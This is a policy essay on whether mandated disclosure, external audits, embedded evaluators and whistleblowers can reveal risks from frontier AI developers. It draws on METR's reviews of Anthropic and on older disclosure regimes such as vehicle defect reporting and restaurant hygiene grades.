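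Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

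The arrangement limited the harm from redactions by letting METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are trusting METR's judgment on this point.

Redactions don't always matter this much. In the spring of 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. When the redacted evidence matters, as it did in November, a regulator or a second evaluator could read it and say publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion.

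### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei called for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are developing during training. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. In November he included the evaluators in his outline for a law.

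Such evaluators could check things that published documents can't prove. For example, someone with access to Anthropic's internal tools could see whether its engineers wait the full 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

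OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, so "embedded" can evidently mean different things. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until standards exist, a company that cites its embedded evaluators should also publish what they could examine, what it refused them and who can end the arrangement.

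### Stating how much an audit proves

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to label each audit with one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know what the auditor took on trust. They recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

For limited assurance, auditors test one system for a few weeks or months and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find glaring problems but not intentional concealment. For moderate assurance, they examine direct evidence for months, interview staff from several departments, and rerun a sample of the company's tests. This can reveal cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice if the sample is representative.

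How the auditors choose the sample matters a great deal. Suppose a company has misreported 3 of its 40 tests and the auditors rerun 10. If they choose the tests at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one of the three is

$$1-\frac{30\cdot 29\cdot 28}{40\cdot 39\cdot 38}\approx 0.59.$$

If the company chooses the tests, the probability could be zero. Even a random sample misses all three about 40% of the time, so a clean result is reassuring but far from proof.

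High assurance would involve several years of monitoring and the right to examine any part of the company. Very high assurance would be strong enough to detect deliberate deception, using tamper-evident records, several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered neither level feasible yet, and thought that even with prompt investment the two levels might not be feasible until 2027.

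They also propose that if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding, as financial auditors may do in some circumstances. A company could then not protect its rating by withholding the most damaging evidence. The rule needs a fair way to settle disputes, because auditors will sometimes ask for too much and companies will have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret.

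### Dependence on developers for access and money

SE Gyges, a blogger, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

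METR has criticized Anthropic while depending on the company for access. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it concluded that the company might have crossed a warning threshold that it had not declared. It took no payment for the November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so these reviews don't show what would happen if it decided that a model was too dangerous to use. METR knows that Anthropic could respond to such a decision by ending METR's access.

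Relying on clients' fees creates a similar problem for evaluators. The standard examples are the accounting firms that failed to expose fraud at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client and to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that level because there are so few frontier developers. Excluding everyone with a financial stake is also hard, since many of the experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

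Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, and would gain from more auditing. But their proposals on payment would mostly make auditors' work harder, which makes the proposals more credible. The researchers wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine. In September, Anthropic wrote that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a critical finding could hurt that business.

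Independent funding alone wouldn't remove the dependence on access, because a company can still decide whether to invite a review at all. As of August, for instance, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of that month's risk report but hadn't done so, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A legal duty, such as the yearly audit Illinois will require from 2028, takes that decision away from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose adding a public body that accredits auditors, inspects their work and can revoke their credentials, like the board that has overseen auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal.

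### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about things a company has hidden even from its evaluators, such as a training run missing from the official list. Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected reporting channels among the safeguards for their highest levels of assurance, and suggest rewarding people who reveal undeclared computing power.

Whistleblowers can show that a particular statement is false, especially if they have documents, but they can't show that the rest of a disclosure is accurate. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because staff may be afraid to speak or may see only a small part of the work. A reporting channel costs little to run, but the person who uses it may lose a job or a career. Whistleblowers don't need the company's permission to speak, but the company pays their salaries, and the law protects only some of them.

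An employee can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so someone has to check their claims. The anonymous accounts of powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, included no test scores. An embedded evaluator who heard the same account could look up the results. For this to work, employees need to be able to contact the evaluators through a channel that their managers can't monitor.

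## How disclosures help detect risks, and where they fail

Even an accurate and complete disclosure prevents harm only if somebody understands it and acts on it. By 2007 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had information linking a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars to fatal accidents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*. The recall, which covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, did not come until 2014, and the defect caused at least 124 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, puts part of the blame on the agency. Jessica Ranucci, writing on a consumer law blog, reports that a single employee screened the 40,000 to 80,000 complaints that arrived each year. Working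 full time, he had between one and a half and three minutes for each, and he immediately set aside 90 percent of them.

### From a sign to a response

A danger is dealt with only if someone measures a sign of it, someone reports that sign, a reader who can interpret the report notices it, and someone with the power to act does so. In the ignition case, the agency had the reports, but nobody recognised in time what they meant.

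Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability. The probabilities here are invented. Testers see a sign of the ability with probability 0.8. If they see it, the sign reaches a report with probability 0.7. If it is in the report, a reader notices it with probability 0.5, and if a reader notices it, somebody acts in time with probability 0.6. The chance of a timely response is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.17.$$

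None of the four steps looks hopeless, yet five out of six such dangers would get no response.

If a second reader is just as good and works independently, the chance that at least one of them notices the sign is $1-(1-0.5)^2 = 0.75$, which raises the total to about 25 percent. In this example, a law that made every developer report every sign would raise the total slightly less, to 24 percent, if there were still only one reader.

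Readers are seldom fully independent, though. They trained at the same few universities and laboratories, use the same checklists, see the same redacted documents and read each other's comments. Suppose that half of all signs are easy to notice and half are hard, and that each reader notices 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones. Each reader still notices half of the signs overall, but two readers together notice 96 percent of the easy ones and only 36 percent of the hard ones. That averages 66 percent, which brings the total to 22 percent instead of 25. A biologist and a former hacker will therefore usually notice more signs together than two biologists.

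A danger may also leave more than one sign. With three independent signs, the chance of a response to at least one would be about 42 percent. But relying on this is risky because the signs may not be independent. In the ignition case, complaints kept arriving for years and went through the same overloaded screening.

Readers also cannot solve the problem by flagging everything. They would miss nothing, but officials would soon stop listening. If that cut the chance of action from 0.6 to 0.2, the total would drop to 11 percent.

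### What recipients need to prepare

Governments that receive reports about AI have one advantage over the road safety agency because there are few frontier developers. Suppose five of them each publish six 300-page documents a year. At two minutes a page, one person could read them all in 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work. It is much harder to find someone who can tell whether $40 is a realistic budget for a simulated attack, or whether a biology test resembles laboratory work.

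Developers recruit from the same pool as outside evaluators and public agencies, and pay far more. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects outside evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff to end up applying there. Public officials face the same temptation. An agency can partly address this by borrowing specialists from universities for a year or two, or by sharing reviewers with an allied country. Foreign reviewers may also have different blind spots.

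To compare developers, readers need a table with a row for each test and columns for the version of the model, the number of trials, the budget, the human score and the open questions. The fictional Larkspur 2 failed in all 20 of its attempts to take over a company network. If a rival's model failed in all 200 of its attempts, both developers might report "no successes", but the table would show upper bounds on the success rate of 14 percent for Larkspur 2 and 1.5 percent for the rival. Old rows should stay in the table so that readers notice when a developer drops a test it used to run.

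An agency should also decide in advance which results will prompt a question, because once a popular product is waiting for release, everyone involved has a reason to explain away a worrying number. Asking takes little effort, so a single success at a dangerous task, a score that has doubled since the last model, or an unexplained missing test can be enough. The threshold for restricting a model should be much higher, because a false alarm would then seriously harm customers and the developer.

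Finally, a reader who notices a possible risk needs to know whom to call, how soon the developer must answer, who can repeat the test and who has the authority to decide on a response, even at a weekend. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive a summary on the fictional Larkspur 3 on 30 June. Without an express power to order tests, the office would need an agreement with a federal agency that can run them. It would also need a list of network operators to warn. It could find gaps in this plan by rehearsing with an invented report.

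### What older disclosure rules achieved

Governments have long required companies to publish facts about their products, finances and pollution. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) rated eight such American policies by whether they had changed the behavior of readers and companies in the direction lawmakers wanted. They rated company accounts, mortgage lending data and Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as highly effective. They found food labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical information moderately effective, and hospital patient safety reports and advance notices of factory closures ineffective.

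One explanation for why some disclosures work better than others is that people use information when it is useful to them, fits how they already make decisions and is easy to understand. A grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. The safety sheets for workplace chemicals did not, since workers understood only about 60 percent of their contents and most could not easily change jobs. The sheets still helped, because companies that bought chemicals read them too. In one early survey, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer substances.

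The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires factories to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. Reported releases fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999, according to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, but the paper questions whether households could organise well enough to put pressure on polluters. Fung and colleagues found that most home buyers, job seekers and investors paid little attention to the figures. Regulators and members of Congress, who had lacked reliable data for years, did use them. Companies cut their releases largely because they feared stricter rules and damage to their reputations.

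Some of the 43 percent decline came from changes in how companies counted, and the substitutes for listed chemicals were not always less toxic, so the figure does not show how much safer people became. Nobody systematically audited the reports. Journalists also ranked factories by pounds released, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases before reducing the danger.

The mortgage rules show most clearly that disclosures are more useful when people have a way to act on them. Banks must report their home loans by the borrower's race, gender and income. Under a separate law, regulators consider how well a bank serves its community when deciding whether to let it merge with another bank. Community groups could therefore use the figures to negotiate with a bank when it most needed approval, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge.

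#### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County introduced its restaurant hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie) reported that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and about 20 percent fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. The decline in hospital cases became one of the most cited results in the field. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators mentioned this result in 61 percent of the later debates on adopting grades that the paper identified.

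Ho and colleagues then showed that the decline probably had another cause. The original study compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California between 1995 and 1999, which works only if both places would otherwise have followed the same trend. They would not have, because Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and cases there were already falling back. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

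Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that their result held when Los Angeles was compared with northern and central California, but acknowledged that it was not significant when compared with the rest of southern California. The answer to that reply, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding just two earlier years of data removes the effect. It also points out that if the grades improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, that too would undermine the original comparison.

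The critics' argument is stronger, because an outbreak just outside the original study period explains the pattern without any effect from the grades. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers, so those still stand. Disclosure therefore improved the published scores, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. This also weakens *Full Disclosure*, which used these grades as its model of successful disclosure, though its findings on mortgages and pollution are based on other studies.

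#### How companies adapt

Companies can also improve the figures they report in ways that defeat the purpose of a rule. American power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year must report their emissions. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, describes research finding that companies with plants on both sides of that threshold cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them at the plants that didn't. An AI company could similarly move risky work from a model it has to report on to one just below the computing threshold.

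In Pennsylvania, which published death rates for heart surgery, more than half of the surgeons surveyed said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Avoiding the hardest cases would make their published results look better. An AI developer can likewise make its results look better by avoiding the hardest tests.

The harshest critics think such failures are normal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that success "requires an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, companies and readers. They draw mostly on examples such as loan terms, medical consent forms and the small print in contracts, and they make an exception for very simple information, such as the Los Angeles grades. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more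 harm than good". A reviewer in The Regulatory Review countered that the two critics overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work.

Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism concerns ordinary people who face an unfamiliar decision once and have no time to study it. It applies well to a nurse who gets a 300-page system card, but much less to an official who reads every developer's reports all year, since they accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. The pollution and workplace rules are consistent with this, since the most useful readers of those disclosures were professionals.

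### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers are still finding out which abilities to look for and have no agreed unit for the danger. They are therefore more likely to leave a warning sign unmeasured than a kitchen inspector, who knows what makes a kitchen dangerous, or a factory, which can weigh what it releases. Publishing can also create danger. Unlike a restaurant's hygiene grade, a detailed account of a model's hacking methods may help an attacker.

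AI also changes much faster than the older rules did. The decline in reported pollution took eleven years. The United States began requiring financial reports from listed companies in the 1930s, but its regulator did not require uniform accounting standards until the 1970s. If a government took forty years to settle how developers should report their tests, the models it set out to regulate would have been out of use for decades by the time it finished.

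The greatest difficulty is that nobody can count the disasters that disclosure prevented. Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant hygiene grades in and around Seattle, but found that hospital cases of food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a 20 percent reduction would have been hard to detect. Catastrophes caused by AI would be far rarer than food poisoning. If one happened every ten years on average, there would be a 37 percent chance of a decade without any even if a disclosure law did nothing, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the law was working.

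Disclosure lets people choose different levels of risk, but for some risks that choice is unacceptable or impossible. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels and let drivers decide, but it banned leaded petrol because lead damages children's brains and lawmakers were not willing to leave some towns with more of it than others. Someone who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start had no chance to choose that risk. By this reasoning, disclosure suits moderate risks that fall on the people who choose them, and is a poor substitute for minimum standards where a single failure could kill thousands of people who did not.

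### The case for disclosure first

Lawmakers who write detailed safety rules early may well regulate the wrong things. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models in its own safety framework, some that hardly mattered could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A legislature may need years to correct such mistakes in a law, whereas a company can rewrite its framework in a few weeks.

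Disclosure rules avoid much of this because they don't have to name the danger. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods become outdated within months. It proposes that developers publish their frameworks and test results, and that lying about compliance be illegal. Lawmakers could then use the evidence to decide whether to regulate further, which is also an answer to the evidence dilemma. A legal duty to publish would also prevent companies from quietly stopping as their models become more dangerous.

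The argument for requiring disclosure first and writing further rules later is strongest for dangers that are still poorly understood. Its weak point is the second stage, when somebody has to turn the evidence into rules. The disclosure-only stage needs an end date or a condition for ending it, or a temporary measure becomes the whole policy. Disclosure rules can also go out of date, for example if they require results on tests that every new model passes.

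Some critics distrust the argument because of who makes it. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his company's commercial ambitions, and thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. That is a reason to have people outside the industry write the reporting rules, but it doesn't show that early safety standards would have worked better.

### The case that disclosure is no longer enough

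In the same essay, Amodei concluded that disclosure alone was no longer enough, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from models that act on their own. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. An airline can't put a new type of aircraft into service just by disclosing its faults.

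His proposal would require a qualified outside body to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's deployment. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

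The invented probabilities illustrate why this might help. Suppose compulsory tests and reports raise the chances of measuring and reporting a sign to 0.95 each, and a power to block raises the chance of action to 0.9. With one reader who notices half of the signs, the overall chance that a sign leads to action rises from 17 to 41 percent. A second independent reader who also notices half would raise it to 61 percent, so a government with strong powers still needs people who can recognise a warning.

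Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to entrench its dominance. Large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones. Requiring tests only for the most expensive models would limit that problem, but not for a start-up trying to compete with the leading companies.

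A power to block models is also open to abuse. The unpublished directive of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models shows how little explanation a government may give. Amodei wants the power limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Any such law would need published criteria and a right of appeal from the start.

The proposal is also in tension with Amodei's own argument for disclosure first, because a list of four risks could leave out others. The two arguments are compatible if lawmakers apply them to different risks. Binding tests make sense for models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, which is already well known in 2026. Open-ended reports remain better for dangers that nobody has identified clearly enough to test for.

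### The case that disclosure does harm

A report can reassure people more than it should. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that the four steps would lead to a response 17 percent of the time if it did. A member of the public then hears of no response. Assuming that there are no false alarms, the chance that the model has the ability is now

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.83}{0.10 \times 0.83 + 0.90} \approx 0.084.$$

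The lack of complaints should have lowered her estimate from 10 percent to just over 8 percent. If she instead concludes from this and the report's length that the model is safe, she is worse off than a neighbour who has seen no report and remains cautious.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that lawmakers, too, may consider the problem solved once they have passed a disclosure law, and avoid harder and more controversial measures. Disclosure can even weaken existing protection. American courts can strike out an oppressive contract term partly because the company hid it, but a company that has disclosed the term in the required form can argue that it hid nothing. An AI developer sued after an accident might similarly point to the paragraph in its system card that mentioned the risk.

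Disclosure could also feed a race between developers. In a later essay that Karpf quotes, Amodei warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". When one developer publishes a large gain in ability, investors have a reason to demand that its rivals catch up, even if that means less testing.

These are real dangers, but most of them depend on what developers disclose and to whom. An entry that includes the upper bound and the untested conditions is less likely to give false reassurance than one that reads "no evidence", and developers can report a startling score to a safety agency in confidence. Secrecy carries the same dangers. People who hear nothing about a model may assume it is harmless, and companies also race in response to rumours. The warning about lawmakers is harder to answer, because better reports would make it easier for legislators to believe they had done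 enough.

### What evidence would decide between them

An AI disclosure law would be hard to judge in the usual way, by comparing places that have the law with places that don't. A safer model in New York would also be a safer model in Texas, leaving no comparison group. The dispute over restaurant grades shows how misleading a poor comparison group can be.

Governments would learn more from reviews of individual incidents, provided investigators recorded which of the four steps failed. If most failures occurred because developers hadn't looked for the danger, that would favour compulsory tests. If developers had reported clear signs of danger but nobody had understood them, the cheapest remedy would be more and better-qualified people to read the reports. If officials had understood the signs but had no power to act, Amodei's case for a power to block would be much stronger. The reviews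 could also test the argument for starting with disclosure. If nearly all the serious incidents of the next two years fell under his four risks, there would be little reason to wait for more evidence before writing rules on them. If many fell outside those risks, he would have moved too soon, at least in proposing a fixed list.

False assurance is easier to study. Researchers could give one group of buyers a bare report, another a full report and a third no report, and see which group took too few precautions against a danger the researchers knew about. To find out whether disclosure speeds up a race, they would need to know when companies started and finished their safety tests, both before and after a rival's announcement. Only the companies have those dates, so a regulator would have to ask for them.

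A government can already measure how often its staff notice warning signs in the reports they read. It could mix 20 reports with planted warning signs into the ordinary ones and count how many of the signs staff noticed. If they noticed ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 27 to 73 percent. This range is wide, but it would replace at least one of the invented probabilities with a measured one.
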